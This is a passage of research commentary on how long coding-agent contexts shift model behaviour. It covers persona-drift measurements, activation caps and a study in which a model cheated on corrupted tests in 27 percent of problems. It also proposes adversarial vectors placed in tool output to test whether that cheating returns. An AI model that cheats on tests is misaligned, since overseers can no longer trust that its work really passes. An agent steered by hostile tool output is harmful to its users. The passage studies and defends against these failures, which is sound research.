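Most of a coding agent's context consists of file contents, test results and error messages. In *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) made a fixed-reference comparison on 57 real sessions with such agents, and the longest one studied ran to 9,643 steps. At various points they copied the context, asked the model an unrelated question and discarded the copy. They also asked the same question after meaningless filler of the same length. One model, asked for its favourite programming language, chose Python after the real session but said after the filler that it had no preferences. After one long session, 17 of 23 models scored at least 0.30 lower on a scale from 0 to 3 for how much their answers sounded like the usual assistant.

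Stating a preference is harmless, and the size of the shift depends on the judge. Across all 57 sessions, five judges disagreed even about the direction of the average change. The shift also depends on the reference. Text from an unrelated coding session shifted the answers about as much as the real session did, so using that text as the reference would have shown little drift.

The comparison works because the question is unrelated to the task. The agent's next action is harder to judge. A correct change to line 212 of a file is almost impossible to predict without the tool output that shows the file, so the reference has to include that output. If the output contains the text that misleads the agent, the reference contains it too.

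Restricting the prompt runs into the same difficulty, because developers write the agent's instructions but not its error messages. A limit on surprisal wouldn't work, because ordinary logs are full of long identifiers. The identifier of a single saved version of a program is often 40 hexadecimal digits, which carry about 160 bits. Summarizing the context doesn't restore the agent's usual behaviour either. In 169 cases where the software had replaced a long history with a summary, Ding and colleagues found an average change of only 0.03 points. Inserting a reminder of about 78 tokens, with an example of a terse answer, restored nearly all the models they measured. An exchange without the reminder repaired the format of answers just as well, so the effect may have little to do with the model's persona.

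Activation limits apply to every token the agent generates, no matter who wrote the context. But limiting activations along the Assistant Axis may be the wrong choice here. Lu and colleagues found that models stay near the assistant's end of the axis while helping with code, so an agent could cheat on its tests without leaving the permitted range. Ding and colleagues also report that steering along one such axis did not restore the usual behaviour.

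*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (Meek, Cox and colleagues, 2026) instead capped activations along a direction that separates cheating from declining to cheat. Qwen3.5-27B was given programming problems with corrupted tests that it could pass only by cheating. It cheated on 27 percent of them without the cap and on 3 percent or less with it, and its success on normal problems did not change significantly. The researchers derived the direction from sessions of up to 120 turns.

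This limit guards against one known fault, and its threshold had to change for a different kind of task. Adding written rules against cheating to the prompt worked just as well, cutting the cheating rate to 2 percent. Meek and colleagues expect such rules to become less effective in long contexts and warn that hostile prompts may undo most of the benefit. The limit doesn't depend on the model continuing to follow an instruction, but they tested it on only one model.

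A developer can include tool output in a search before release by putting the trainable vectors where a file or web page would go. If the search succeeds, the developer learns which sources the agent shouldn't read unsupervised, or where it should stop and ask a person, as Cohen and colleagues' cautious imitator does. A failed search would provide little evidence about the next tool someone connects. The most useful test would be to run the search with the agent's activation cap on and count how many more vectors it takes to bring the cheating back.
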